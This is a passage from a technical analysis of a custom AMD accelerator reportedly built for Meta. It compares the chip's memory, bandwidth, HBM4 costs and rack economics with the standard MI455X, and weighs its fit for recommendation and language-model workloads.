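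Neither AMD nor Meta has linked the 288 GB MI450X that Peddie describes to Meta's order, and the similar name is not evidence of a connection. The MI450X would be a natural compromise for Meta, with twice the reported memory of the custom part.

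## What the specifications imply about performance and cost

AMD and Meta have not published a specification for the custom part, so the figures for it below are inferences from AMD's figures for the standard MI455X and the die and stack counts that Shan and colleagues reported. These inferences would be wrong if SemiAnalysis miscounted, or if Meta has changed the design since July.

| Per accelerator | Standard MI455X (published) | Custom Meta part (inferred) | Custom part's share |
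|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Work group processors | 256 | 128 | 50% |
| Peak arithmetic at 4 bits | 40.3 PFLOPS | 20.1 PFLOPS | 50% |
| Peak arithmetic at 8 bits | 20 PFLOPS | 10 PFLOPS | 50% |
| Shared cache | 192 MB | 96 MB | 50% |
| Memory | 12 × 36 GB = 432 GB | 6 × 24 GB = 144 GB | 33% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 9.8 to 17.5 TB/s | 42% to 75% |

A PFLOPS is a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second, and a work group processor is one of the repeated blocks that perform them. Cozma and colleagues count 32 active blocks on each compute die, running at up to 2.4 GHz. The arithmetic rows use the same clock speed for the custom part, but AMD could raise it somewhat because a smaller chip is easier to cool. The cache row is based on the assumption that the custom part has only one of the standard part's two fabric and cache dies.

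Meta's version reportedly has fewer and shorter memory stacks, so its memory capacity would fall by more than its arithmetic throughput. The standard part has 10.7 GB for each PFLOPS of 4-bit arithmetic, and the custom part would have 7.2 GB, a third less.

If Meta's rack also holds 72 accelerators, it would have 10.4 TB of HBM4 and peak 4-bit arithmetic of 1.45 million trillion operations per second, compared with 31.1 TB and 2.9 million trillion for the standard rack. It would have half the memory of a rack of 72 Nvidia Rubins, which has 20.7 TB. Shan and colleagues give each Rubin 17.5 PFLOPS at 8 bits, so Meta's rack would have 57% of the Rubin rack's 8-bit arithmetic. If SemiAnalysis's die and stack counts are correct, so is its claim that the custom rack falls well short of Rubin.

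### Memory bandwidth

Halving the number of stacks halves the bandwidth only if each stack runs at the same speed, and AMD has published three speeds for this generation. AMD's 2025 figure for the full part, which Tom's Hardware still used in its July story about Meta's chip, was 19.6 TB/s, or 1.63 TB/s per stack. The launch figure was 23.3 TB/s, or 1.94 TB/s per stack. Peddie also gives 23.3 TB/s for the MI450X, but from eight stacks, which requires 2.91 TB/s per stack.

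| Speed per stack taken from | Bandwidth | Per GB of memory | Per PFLOPS at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's 2025 figure | 9.8 TB/s | 68 GB/s | 0.49 TB/s |
| MI455X at launch | 11.7 TB/s | 81 GB/s | 0.58 TB/s |
| MI450X | 17.5 TB/s | 121 GB/s | 0.87 TB/s |
| *Standard MI455X, for comparison* | *23.3 TB/s* | *54 GB/s* | *0.58 TB/s* |

In all three cases, the custom part has more bandwidth per gigabyte than the standard part. At the launch speed, it could read its entire memory in about 12 milliseconds, compared with 19 for the MI455X. This supports the claim in Tom's Hardware that the chip offers better bandwidth for the money, at least for money spent on memory.

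Bandwidth per unit of arithmetic is less certain. It could be 16% lower than in the standard part, the same, or 50% higher. The difference would affect software that spends most of its time waiting for memory, so the range matters for judging the chip on either kind of work.

The middle figure, 11.7 TB/s, is the best estimate. The highest is technically plausible, since AMD has shown that an accelerator of this generation can use memory that fast, but such memory is more expensive. Shan and colleagues write that Nvidia needs a much higher grade of HBM4 than AMD to run each connection at 10.7 gigabits per second, and the MI450X needs about 11.4. 董 writes in *三星HBM4报价为HBM3E三倍，押注AI算力军备竞赛重塑定价权* that Samsung is using speeds of 11.7 gigabits per second to justify a higher price. A buyer that had already cut the memory to save money would have little reason to pay extra for speed in work that SemiAnalysis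 thinks is less sensitive to bandwidth.

### Network links and processors

If the custom part keeps all its input/output, as Ma and colleagues assumed, its scale-up bandwidth per PFLOPS doubles from 0.09 to 0.18 TB/s.

The six smaller switches that Shan and colleagues describe could reverse that result. If they carry all the traffic between accelerators, the custom part has only about 60% of the standard part's link bandwidth per unit of arithmetic. The custom part's ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2 times the standard part's.

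The package layout doesn't show whether the custom part's links are as fast as the MI455X's. Shan and colleagues write that the MI455X has two identical input/output dies with 72 lanes each. One die connects to other accelerators, and the second connects to the CPU and the network cards. A custom part with both dies could keep every link. If AMD had cut the package in half and left only one die, its 72 lanes would have to serve both purposes, and the links would be slower.

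Prickett Morgan (2026) reports in *The Rackscale AI System Roadmaps That AMD Is Using To Chase Money* that a standard rack has 18 CPUs and that the largest version of AMD's Venice has 256 cores. With that version, a rack would have 4,608 cores, or 64 per accelerator. Replacing the accelerators with half-size ones would leave the number of cores per accelerator unchanged but double the cores per PFLOPS, from 1.6 to 3.2.

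CPU memory also becomes larger relative to HBM4. The reference design has 18 TB of CPU memory per rack, at 1 TB per CPU, compared with 31.1 TB of HBM4 in a standard rack and 10.4 TB in Meta's. Since Meta can keep embedding tables in CPU memory, the loss of HBM4 may matter less for recommendation than the chip's specification suggests.

But the rack has no more CPUs than before. If CPUs limit how much ranking a rack can do, a standard rack would do no more than Meta's and would leave some of its accelerator silicon idle, so the smaller chip avoids waste. If accelerators are the limit, Meta's rack does about half as much ranking as a standard one, and Meta would have to buy twice as many racks to do the same work. The cost comparison depends mostly on which case is closer to reality.

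### The price of HBM4

Memory has become one of the largest expenses in AI computing. *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), by the market researcher TrendForce, estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These shares cover every kind of memory, not only HBM.

The three main HBM suppliers agree prices with customers once a year, as TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) explains, so prices can jump between one year's deliveries and the next. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports TrendForce's estimate for HBM4 as at least $2.05 per gigabit in 2026 and $3 to $5.50 in 2027, or at least $16.40 per GB this year and $24 to $44 next year. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart,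 2026) cites a Korean newspaper's figures of $600 for a 36 GB stack, rising to $1,300. That is about $16.70 per GB, rising to $36, close to TrendForce's estimates.

AMD may pay more than the average. The investment bank Cantor heard at an industry conference in August that SK hynix was charging Nvidia $32 per GB, Broadcom $36 and AMD $40, according to 박 (2026), *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*. These are probably 2027 prices, because Cantor also heard that suppliers had sold all of that year's HBM and had settled HBM4 prices. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix’s HBM4 Push Puts HBM, General Memory Pricing* (2026) reports a similar estimate from the brokerage Fubon, $31 to $32 for Nvidia and $35 to $36 for other buyers. These figures all come from analysts or unnamed people in the industry, and AMD's contracts are private.

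An example can therefore use two prices, TrendForce's 2026 minimum of $16.40 per GB and Cantor's figure of $40 per GB for AMD. The second may be more relevant because Meta is likely to receive much of its first gigawatt in 2027.

Shorter stacks also cost more per gigabyte. TrendForce expects a premium of roughly 10% to 20% for eight layers over twelve, according to *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026). Every stack needs a logic die at the bottom, and an 8-Hi stack spreads the cost of that die over fewer gigabytes.

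### What the smaller memory saves

The custom part has 288 GB less memory than the standard one. At $16.40 per GB, that would save $4,723, or $4,250 to $4,490 after the premium for shorter stacks. At $40 per GB, the saving after that premium would be $10,370 to $10,940.

This comparison replaces one standard part with one custom part, which has only half the compute. A buyer who needs a fixed amount of compute would need two custom parts, with 288 GB in total, to match one standard part with 432 GB. That saves 144 GB, half the saving in the one-for-one comparison, and the premium applies to twice as many short stacks.

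| Memory cost | At $16.40 per GB (2026) | At $40 per GB (AMD, probably 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| One standard part, 432 GB | $7,080 | $17,280 |
| One custom part, 144 GB | $2,600 to $2,830 | $6,340 to $6,910 |
| Saving, one custom part for one standard part | $4,250 to $4,490 | $10,370 to $10,940 |
| Saving, two custom parts for one standard part | $1,420 to $1,890 | $3,460 to $4,610 |

Memory cost falls by 20% to 27% for the same arithmetic throughput, even though each accelerator has two-thirds less memory (144 GB instead of 432 GB).

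AMD buys the memory, so the saving goes to AMD first, and Meta benefits only to the extent that AMD lowers its price. Peddie notes that AMD does not publish an average selling price for any Instinct accelerator, so outsiders cannot check how much of the saving it passes on. The custom part also has half the compute silicon and probably a smaller package. Neither has a public price, but Meta would need the same total number of compute dies to get the same computing power.

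### Memory in short supply

The main reason to use less memory may be limited supply rather than cost. Suppliers cannot make enough HBM, so a chip designer who uses less of it in each accelerator can build more accelerators. Cantor heard that Nvidia was turning to eight-layer stacks for this reason, to keep shipments at around 15 million GPUs, and not because customers wanted less memory.

A standard MI455X uses 144 memory layers (twelve stacks of twelve), and Meta's custom part uses 48 (six stacks of eight). The layers in one standard part would therefore be enough for three custom parts, which together have 50% more computing power than the standard part. If memory limits how many accelerators AMD can deliver, Meta could get more computing power from the smaller chip even if it saved nothing on the price.

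Memory will probably limit accelerator production in 2027. Sean calculates from TrendForce's figures that Samsung and SK hynix will raise their capacity for stacking memory by about 42% by the end of that year, while capacity for the packaging that joins memory to processors will grow by about 83%. TrendForce expects eight-layer HBM4 to overtake twelve-layer in the second half of 2027. Meta's recommendation teams chose a chip that looked odd at the time but now suits the market, though nothing suggests that they foresaw the shortage.

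Samsung and SK hynix aim to start volume shipments of eight-layer HBM4 to Nvidia only in the second quarter of 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*). Unless AMD has an earlier arrangement of its own, it may ship few custom parts to Meta before then and would pay 2027 prices for most of their memory.

### Costs that do not halve

A half-size accelerator still needs a place in the rack and connections to every switch and to the wider network. Shan and colleagues estimate that the backplane and internal cables of a standard Helios rack cost $68,928, or $957 per accelerator. They estimate that the scale-out network of a very large cluster costs about $8,000 per accelerator when each accelerator has two network cards.

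Together these cost about $9,000 per part. A buyer who replaces one standard part with two custom parts pays that amount twice, and the extra $9,000 is more than the $1,420 to $4,610 saved on memory. A system built from custom parts with a full set of links would therefore cost more than a standard system with the same computing power.

Meta can avoid some of this by using one network card per accelerator instead of two. The scale-out cost would fall by perhaps half, and two custom parts would cost about as much to connect as one standard part. The extra cabling would then use up $957 of the memory saving, leaving about $460 to $3,650. But Meta would lose the doubled bandwidth to other racks.

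Other costs, including those of the CPUs, switches, cabinet and cooling, would also double with the number of racks, but they have no public price. Shan and colleagues report that Helios needs more than 550 retimers, chips that clean up weakened signals on the copper cables. They expect about 85% of the scale-up links in Meta's deployment to need retimers, so Meta's version seems to have this expense too. Recommendation workloads are supposed to use the CPUs, so if Meta would otherwise have bought separate CPU servers, the additional processors are part of what it is paying for.

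### A gigawatt of accelerators

Meta has committed to buying one gigawatt of AMD hardware. At 225 to 245 kilowatts per rack, that is 4,080 to 4,440 standard racks, with 294,000 to 320,000 accelerators. Both counts will be lower if the companies' one-gigawatt figure also includes cooling equipment and other building loads.

The custom part's power consumption is unknown, so the number of custom parts in a gigawatt is too. Suppose that accelerators draw 80% of a standard rack's power and that the half-size version draws half as much. Meta's rack would then draw 60% of the standard amount, or 135 to 147 kilowatts, and a gigawatt would hold 490,000 to 533,000 custom parts. They would have 83% of the arithmetic of a gigawatt of standard parts. More generally, if accelerators account for a share *f* of rack power:

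arithmetic per gigawatt, relative to standard racks = 1 / (2 − f)

This cannot exceed 1, because the CPUs, switches and fans use power regardless of the accelerator's size. The smaller chip is therefore at a disadvantage where electricity is scarce, on any work limited by its arithmetic speed.

The three comparisons below start from a gigawatt of standard accelerators and use the 80% assumption for power. Each keeps either the number of accelerators, the power or the arithmetic the same.

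| What stays the same | Custom parts | Power | Memory saving at $16.40 per GB | Memory saving at $40 per GB | Extra cables and scale-out network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accelerators | 294,000 to 320,000 | 0.6 GW | $1.2 to $1.4 billion | $3.0 to $3.5 billion | None |
| Power | 490,000 to 533,000 | 1 GW | $0.7 to $0.9 billion | $1.7 to $2.2 billion | $1.8 to $1.9 billion |
| Arithmetic | 588,000 to 640,000 | 1.2 GW | $0.4 to $0.6 billion | $1.0 to $1.5 billion | $2.6 to $2.9 billion |

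Shilov's estimate in Tom's Hardware that Meta could save "tens of millions of dollars" is far too low for the memory saving. At the 2026 price, Meta would save that much on 2,300 to 23,000 accelerators, less than 8% of those in the first gigawatt. For the whole gigawatt, even the smallest figure in the table is about $400 million.

The estimate of "tens of millions" for Meta's overall saving could be too low, or Meta could lose money. If one custom part does nearly the same ranking work as one standard part, Meta needs no additional accelerators and saves billions of dollars, provided that AMD passes the saving on. If the work needs the same total arithmetic, the extra networking costs more than the memory saves. The equal-power row is closest to the contract, which is measured in gigawatts. In that row, Meta roughly breaks even at the higher memory price and loses money at the lower one.

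The warrant is worth an average of $12.9 billion per gigawatt, about four to ten times the memory saving in the most favourable row. It should not affect the choice of chip unless its hidden terms favour one.

### How much recommendation work is enough

Shilov's case for a lower cost of ownership requires Meta to run the custom part mainly on recommendation. How strict that condition has to be depends on three ratios, each comparing one custom part with one standard part:

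- *k* is the lifetime cost, including a share of the rack, network and electricity
- *a* is the amount of recommendation work done per hour
- *b* is the amount of language-model work done per hour

Let *r* be the share of the hardware's working life that goes to recommendation, and suppose that an hour of either kind of work on a standard part is equally valuable. The custom part then does *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b* as much useful work for *k* times the cost. It is the better purchase when its share of the work is larger than its share of the cost, which means:

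r > (k − b) / (a − b)

If the custom part costs 70% as much as the standard one, does 90% of the recommendation work and does 40% of the language-model work, Meta would break even when the chip spends (0.7 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4), or 60%, of its time on recommendation and the other 40% on language models.

The table holds *b* at 0.4, a value between the custom part's share of the memory (one third) and its share of the arithmetic (one half). Real values will vary with the model.

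| Recommendation work done (*a*) | Cost 60% (*k* = 0.6) | Cost 70% | Cost 80% | Cost 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 90% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 80% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Never |
| 70% | 67% | 100% | Never | Never |

The savings on memory alone would put Meta towards the right of this table. Fortune's figure of up to $100 billion for six gigawatts implies roughly $55,000 in AMD revenue for each accelerator in a standard rack, including its share of the CPUs and other parts. A memory saving of $4,250 to $10,940 is 8% to 20% of that, which gives a *k* of 0.80 to 0.92. Having half the compute silicon and a lower electricity bill would reduce *k* further, but counting the network and the building, which the $55,000 mostly excludes, would raise it. For *k* to reach 0.7, AMD would probably have to charge much less for the silicon as well as the memory.

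If the custom part costs 80% as much as the standard part over its life (*k* = 0.8), it is worth buying only if it does recommendation work at more than 80% of the standard part's speed. It can do that only if ranking leaves much of the larger standard chip unused. If ranking speed instead rises in proportion to arithmetic, the custom part is half as fast (*a* = 0.5), and it must cost less than half as much over its life to be worth buying, however much recommendation work Meta runs.

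The formula also assumes that the two kinds of work are equally valuable. If an hour of language-model work is worth *v* times as much as an hour of recommendation, the condition becomes:

r / (1 − r) > v(k − b) / (a − k)

In the first example, doubling the value of language-model work raises the break-even share from 60% to 75%. A choice that was initially sound could therefore have become a poor one as Meta shifted towards language models.

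## Studies of recommendation workloads

The case for the custom part is that recommendation models need more work from the host processor (the server's CPU) than language models do, and less memory and arithmetic from each accelerator. Judging by what Meta's engineers have published about their advertising system, this argument fits older recommendation models fairly well. Since late 2024, though, Meta has moved much of the host's work onto accelerators and made the models much larger.

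### One ad request

Most of these models descend from the deep learning recommendation model, or DLRM, which researchers at Facebook published in 2019. As Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, a DLRM has a sparse part that looks up embeddings and a dense part that combines them to predict whether someone will click or buy. The dense part was originally only a few layers deep.

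*GRACE* (2026) describes how, when someone opens Instagram, the system first discards ads whose advertisers have excluded that person. This is mostly database work, which suits a CPU with plenty of ordinary memory.

The next step, retrieval, cuts tens of millions of ads to a few thousand. Meta's retrieval system, Andromeda, runs on Nvidia's Grace Hopper, which joins a CPU and a GPU with a fast link (Meta, 2024). Matt Steiner, the Meta vice-president responsible for ad infrastructure, told Sekar and Lyons in *Meta VP Matt Steiner on Ads Infra, GPUs, MTIA, and LLM-Written Kernels* that memory limits retrieval somewhat more than computation does. Meta therefore asked Nvidia for a custom configuration with a lot of memory and enough bandwidth to keep the GPU busy.

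The system then has to turn raw data about the person and the ads into inputs for the ranking model. The host processor used to limit this step. In a post about its Adaptive Ranking Model, which has ranked ads on Instagram since late 2025, Meta (2026) describes GPUs being underused while they waited for this data. Meta moved the preparation to GPU machines and rewrote it as GPU code instead of adding CPUs. Andromeda had already done something similar, making feature extraction more than 100 times faster than the CPU components it replaced.

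The ranking model looks up embeddings for the person and each remaining ad. Memory capacity is the main constraint on keeping the embedding tables on the accelerator, and bandwidth limits how fast it can read them. The model then multiplies embeddings together to find useful combinations, such as a person's interest in running and an ad for shoes. These calculations use small, irregular matrices, so the accelerator spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. *Kunlun* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models used 3% to 15% of a GPU's peak arithmetic throughput, compared with 40% to 60% for language models.

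Newer models also apply attention, the central operation of language models, to a person's past actions. This step and the dense layers after it depend more on arithmetic. Finally, the model estimates each ad's probability of success, and the system weighs that probability against the ad's value to the advertiser. This last step takes little computation.

| Step | Main limit | Custom part's speed relative to the standard part |
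|---|---|---|
| Checking eligibility | Host processor and its memory | About 100% |
| Retrieval | Accelerator memory and bandwidth | 42% to 75% |
| Preparing inputs, older method | Host processor | About 100% |
| Preparing inputs, newer method | Accelerator | About 50% |
| Embedding lookups on the accelerator | Memory capacity, then bandwidth | 42% to 75% |
| Combining features | Memory bandwidth | 42% to 75% |
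| Attention and dense layers | Arithmetic | About 50% |

The last column is an estimate based on the reported specifications. It assumes that each step has only one limit and that the data fits in memory. A real request mixes these limits, and Meta (2026) notes that a single ad request may pass through several families of models.

Recommendation models leave much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle, largely because the processor is waiting for data from memory. The custom part probably has about half the standard part's memory bandwidth as well as less arithmetic capacity, so low arithmetic use is a weak reason to choose it. It would nearly match the standard part's speed only where the host processor, or the connection to it, is the bottleneck.

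*Streamlining Recommendation Model Training on AMD Instinct™ GPUs* (Srikrishnan, Meng and colleagues at AMD, 2026) states that recommendation models load the CPU–GPU link more heavily than language models do. A faster link would help with this, but more CPU cores would help only if the CPU itself were too slow.

### The size of an embedding table

Zhang and colleagues publish several settings that represent Meta's production lookups. In one of them, each example uses five tables and 55 rows from each table. A row holds 192 numbers of two bytes. If an example pairs one person with one ad, and retrieval leaves 3,000 ads, the sums are:

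- one row: 192 × 2 = 384 bytes
- one billion rows: 384 GB
- rows for one ad: 5 × 55 × 384 = 105,600 bytes, or about 106 KB
- rows for 3,000 ads: 317 MB

A billion rows would fit on one standard MI455X, which has 432 GB, but would need three of the custom parts. They would also fit in the 1 TB of ordinary memory attached to each CPU in the Helios reference design. Meta's full models use hundreds of tables, so they can need much more memory.

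Keeping the tables beside the CPU works well for older models because these models add the 55 rows from each table together before using them. If the CPU does the adding, it sends only five combined rows per ad, or 5.8 MB per request instead of 317 MB. Over a 64 GB/s link, roughly the speed of PCIe 5.0, that takes 0.09 milliseconds instead of 5. The best technical argument for giving each accelerator more CPU is that the CPU has room for the tables and can reduce traffic on the link by a factor of 55.

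Models that apply attention to a person's history need each past action separately, so the CPU cannot add them up before sending them to the accelerator. The traffic is still manageable, because Meta's Adaptive Ranking Model processes the history once per request and shares the result among all the ads. A history of 5,000 actions at 384 bytes each is 1.9 MB. Longer histories increase the accelerator's computation much more than the traffic over the link.

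When the tables are in HBM, bandwidth matters even though the reads are small and scattered. In the setting above, a batch of 65,536 examples reads 6.9 GB of rows. Zhang and colleagues measured 1.48 milliseconds for this on AMD's MI350X, or 4.7 TB/s. That is 58% of the chip's peak bandwidth, although its caches may have supplied some of the data. Ma and colleagues' point that scattered reads need less bandwidth therefore holds for tables in CPU memory but not for tables in HBM, where the bandwidth-per-dollar argument in Tom's Hardware is more relevant.

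Some newer recommendation systems need HBM for both embeddings and user histories. *When KV Meets Embeddings* (2026) studies generative recommenders, which use a large attention model to choose items. These systems can store intermediate results, as language models do, to avoid reprocessing a person's history. For a history of 8,000 to 15,000 actions, the results take up 60 to 184 MB per person. A machine with eight 141 GB GPUs, each with almost as much memory as the custom part's reported 144 GB, could hold these results for only about 3,000 to 6,000 active users.

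The frequently used embeddings in that study were more than ten times as large as the GPUs' memory. Tripling the accelerator's memory to 432 GB would not make room for them all, so a large store beside the CPU would still be useful. But the extra HBM could hold more users' histories, and the accelerator would fetch data or repeat work less often.

### Training on the MI350X

The best evidence on how AMD hardware handles Meta's recommendation models comes from Zhang and colleagues at Meta and AMD. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of AMD GPUs for inference and trains recommendation models on tens of thousands of MI350Xs, each with 288 GB of memory.

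The engineers compared the MI350X with Nvidia's B200, which has 180 GB of memory, on ten production models, using the same number of GPUs and the same batch size (the number of examples processed together). The last column below adds an estimate of the memory needed for the parameters alone, at two bytes each and spread evenly across the GPUs.

| Model | GPUs | Longest history | Parameters | MI350X speed relative to B200 | Parameters per GPU |
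|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 512 | 100 million | 82% | Under 0.1 GB |
| B | 8 | 256 | 100 billion | 114% | 25 GB |
| C | 64 | 200 | 200 billion | 121% | 6 GB |
| D | 64 | 1,000 | 300 billion | 98% | 9 GB |
| E | 64 | 200 | 300 billion | 94% | 9 GB |
| F | 128 | 1,000 | 3.6 trillion | 92% | 56 GB |
| G | 64 | 200 | 30 billion | 92% | 1 GB |
| H | 64 | 24,600 | 500 billion | 96% | 16 GB |
| I | 80 | 4,096 to 8,192 | 1.9 trillion | 102% | 48 GB |
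| J | 24 | 700 | 20 billion | 130% | 2 GB |

The MI350X ran at 101.2% of the B200's speed on average (geometric mean). This comparison applies to Meta's own machines, which run the MI350X at 1,000 watts but the B200 at 750 watts instead of its usual 1,000 so that air can cool it. The MI350X was 30% to 70% slower at matrix multiplication, which makes up a larger share of the work in newer models.

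Each of the ten models' parameters would fit in the 144 GB of a single custom accelerator. Even at four bytes per parameter, the largest model would need about 113 GB. Three quarters of Meta's training jobs for these models use 64 GPUs or fewer, so most would also fit within a 72-accelerator rack. These figures support the idea that recommendation workloads can run with less memory.

The rest of the memory holds activations, the intermediate results that training keeps until it updates the model, and these grow with the batch size. When the engineers used the MI350X's extra memory for larger batches, its speed rose from 98% to 102% of the B200's on model D, from 94% to 110% on E and from 92% to 95% on F.

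Other models gained more. A feed-ranking model ran 26% faster after engineers increased the batch size, kept more activations and changed where they stored the embeddings. On a feed-ranking model, changing the storage alone gave a gain of more than 10%, which suggests that keeping embedding tables in CPU memory slows the model modestly. The extra memory also let Meta increase a feed-ranking model from 8 attention layers to 20, which would have required more B200s.

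A model that recommends friends gives a rough idea of how much speed a half-size chip would lose. Doubling its batch size on the MI350X made training 26% faster, quadrupling it made training 46% faster, and a sixfold increase made it 51% faster. A simple formula fits these results closely:

relative speed at *b* times the original batch size = b / (0.41 + 0.59b)

The formula implies that 41% of the time at the original batch size is fixed overhead, such as starting each operation, and 59% depends on the number of examples. A chip with half the arithmetic throughput and bandwidth would double only the second portion, so it would run at 1 / (0.41 + 1.18), or 63%, of the full chip's speed.

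The standard MI455X is faster than the MI350X, so fixed overhead would take up more of its time and halving the chip would slow it less. If the MI455X did the variable work three times as fast as the MI350X, a half-size version would run at about 76% of the full chip's speed. That is still too slow to break even if the custom part's lifetime cost is 80% of the standard part's, which would require 80% of the speed. With larger batches, which use the hardware more efficiently, the half-size chip's relative speed would fall closer to 50%. These estimates rest on one model on an older chip, but they show that small, inefficient operations strengthen the case for a smaller accelerator without necessarily making it a good purchase.

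The custom part would have half the memory of the MI350X but roughly 50% more bandwidth and about twice the 8-bit arithmetic throughput. It would be more powerful for many jobs but have much less room for activations, whereas Meta's engineers have been redesigning models to use more memory. Meta's own recommendation training chip, the MTIA 300, has a lot of memory relative to its compute, with 216 GB and 1.2 PFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic, according to SiliconANGLE.

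### Scaling laws

A scaling law describes how much a model improves as its developers give it more computation. Hou and colleagues express it in terms of normalized entropy (NE), a measure of prediction error in which lower is better:

NE(C) = NE₀ − η log(C / C₀)

C is the computation used, C₀ is a starting amount, NE₀ is the error at that amount, and η is how quickly the error falls. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore gives roughly the same improvement. The gains are small but valuable at Meta's size. *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers, reports that reducing NE by 0.02% is enough to affect revenue measurably.

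Hou and colleagues compared their Kunlun design with two earlier ones at about 6, 60 and 180 billion operations per example. Kunlun's advantage over the older design, Wukong, grew from 0.31% to 0.79%. The models used different inputs at each size, so this comparison alone does not establish a scaling law. However, they also found a predictable relationship when they varied the amount of computation.

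Xiong and colleagues found a similar pattern for models of a person's past actions, using histories of up to 5,000. *Data-Efficient Scaling-Law Discovery for Recommendation Systems via Coupled Hyperparameter Scaling* (2026) reports that Meta has since used scaling laws to choose designs for 34 model updates in its ad systems, with an average NE improvement of 0.66%. Meta therefore has a commercial reason to keep making recommenders larger.

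GEM, the large model from which Meta trains smaller ad-ranking models, has trillions of embedding parameters and trains on several thousand GPUs. In 12 months, Meta quadrupled the computation used to train GEM and doubled the share of the GPUs' peak arithmetic throughput that GEM uses (Meta, 2026), so the amount of hardware needed probably about doubled.

| Model | Share of peak arithmetic used |
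|---|---|
| Earlier recommenders, according to Hou and colleagues | 3% to 15% |
| GEM, in training | 20% to 25% |
| Adaptive Ranking Model, in use | 35% |
| Kunlun, on B200 | 37% |
| Language models, according to Hou and colleagues | 40% to 60% |

The Adaptive Ranking Model, which serves live requests, has about a trillion parameters. Meta says it uses about as much computation per token as leading language models, around 10 billion operations, but the model has to respond in roughly a tenth of a second. Its embeddings take up nearly a terabyte, so Meta divides them among several GPUs.

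A smaller accelerator can make it harder to respond quickly. Scoring 3,000 ads separately at 180 billion operations each would require 540 trillion operations. At 35% of peak 8-bit throughput, this would take one standard part about 77 milliseconds and one custom part about 154. Meta could split the request between two custom parts or avoid much of the work by sharing calculations among the ads, but it would have to do one or the other at a smaller model size than with the standard part.

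Larger recommenders do not need heavy computation at every stage. Xiong and colleagues run their large model in advance, when a person does something important, and save a compact summary. The model that ranks ads during a request uses less than one forty-fifth as much computation on the person's history. Meta could run the large model on standard accelerators and the lighter ranking model on custom ones. Kunlun skips some operations in alternate layers, which cuts computation by about 43% without making predictions worse.

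### Recommenders from 2027 to 2030

The custom part could run the recommenders of the next few years, but it would probably be a poor match for the most demanding ones. Parts that Meta installs in 2027 may still be in use in 2030. By then, a design based on the recommenders of 2025 or earlier would be serving models with longer histories, more attention layers and perhaps generative retrieval. In late 2024, Meta expected the complexity of its retrieval models to grow another thousandfold.

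Input preparation has been moving to GPUs, and *GRACE* describes how generative retrieval would move some eligibility checks there too. Such a system generates ad identifiers directly, so it has to apply advertisers' rules while the model is running. These changes weaken the argument for more CPU per accelerator. Host memory would remain useful for large embedding tables, but Meta could add memory to each CPU without halving the number of accelerators.

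Memory per accelerator is also likely to constrain training more. Once GEM's parameters are spread across its GPUs, activations take up most of the memory on each one. Long histories push some GPUs close to their memory limit, and Meta then has to discard results and recalculate them. Meta has reduced the problem by storing activations at lower precision and could do the same on the custom part. However, a chip with a third of the standard part's memory would need these measures sooner.

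The custom design might have an advantage in communication. Bland, Antunes and colleagues (2026) write in *HCCL* that communication takes up a growing share of training time in recommendation, mostly because accelerators need to exchange embeddings. The advantage depends on whether AMD kept the standard part's full links, which is still uncertain.

Communication can also occupy some of the accelerator's computing units, as Meta (2026) explains in its account of the MTIA 300. When Meta trained GEM, exchanging data occupied about 24 of these units on each GPU and reduced the GPU's efficiency by up to 15%. Special software cut the number of units to one for the most common type of exchange. Without similar software for AMD, the same overhead would take up a larger share of a half-size chip.

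Meta could use the custom part for lighter ranking models, older DLRMs and moderate training jobs for several years. It runs many of these jobs, and they will not disappear as soon as larger models arrive. It is less certain that there will be enough of this work to occupy hundreds of thousands of accelerators through 2030, as the models that bring the largest gains increasingly need the arithmetic and memory that the custom part lacks.

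## Studies of language-model workloads

Shan and colleagues call the custom part "terrible for LLM training & inferencing." Nobody has published a measurement of the chip running a language model, but estimates based on the specifications inferred above are less severe. They suggest that a rack of custom parts could run a trillion-parameter model, generating text at a little under half the speed of a standard rack and keeping less than a third as many long conversations in memory.

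### Weights and the key-value cache

A language model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt, many tokens at a time, and then generates the answer one token at a time. Engineers call the stages prefill and decode. Both need the model's parameters, or weights, in memory:

weights in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A four-bit format takes slightly more than four bits per parameter because it also stores scaling factors, each shared by a group of numbers. In MXFP4, which AMD has favoured, 32 numbers share one 8-bit factor, so each parameter takes 4.25 bits. AMD rates its 288 GB MI350 accelerators for models of up to 520 billion parameters, which would occupy 260 GB at four bits each, or 90% of the memory. At the same proportion, the custom accelerator would hold roughly 260 billion parameters and the standard MI455X roughly 780 billion.

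The second large item is the key-value cache. To choose each new token, the model refers back to every earlier token in the conversation. The accelerator avoids repeating that work by storing two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in each layer of the model. Every conversation needs its own cache:

cache in bytes = conversations × tokens in each × layers × numbers per layer × bytes per number

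DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 61 layers and compresses each token's keys and values to 576 numbers per layer. At one byte per number, a token takes 35 KB and 8,192 tokens take 288 MB, close to the 290 MB that Shan and colleagues estimate. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, needs far more, storing 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 126 layers, or 258 KB per token, also at one byte each. One conversation at its limit of about 128,000 tokens would fill 33 GB, nearly a quarter of the custom accelerator's 144 GB.

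Coding agents have made conversations of that length common. SemiAnalysis recorded its staff's work with these agents for about three months and found a median prompt of 140,000 tokens and a median output of 396. In DeepSeek-R1's compact format, a 140,000-token prompt takes up 4.9 GB of memory.

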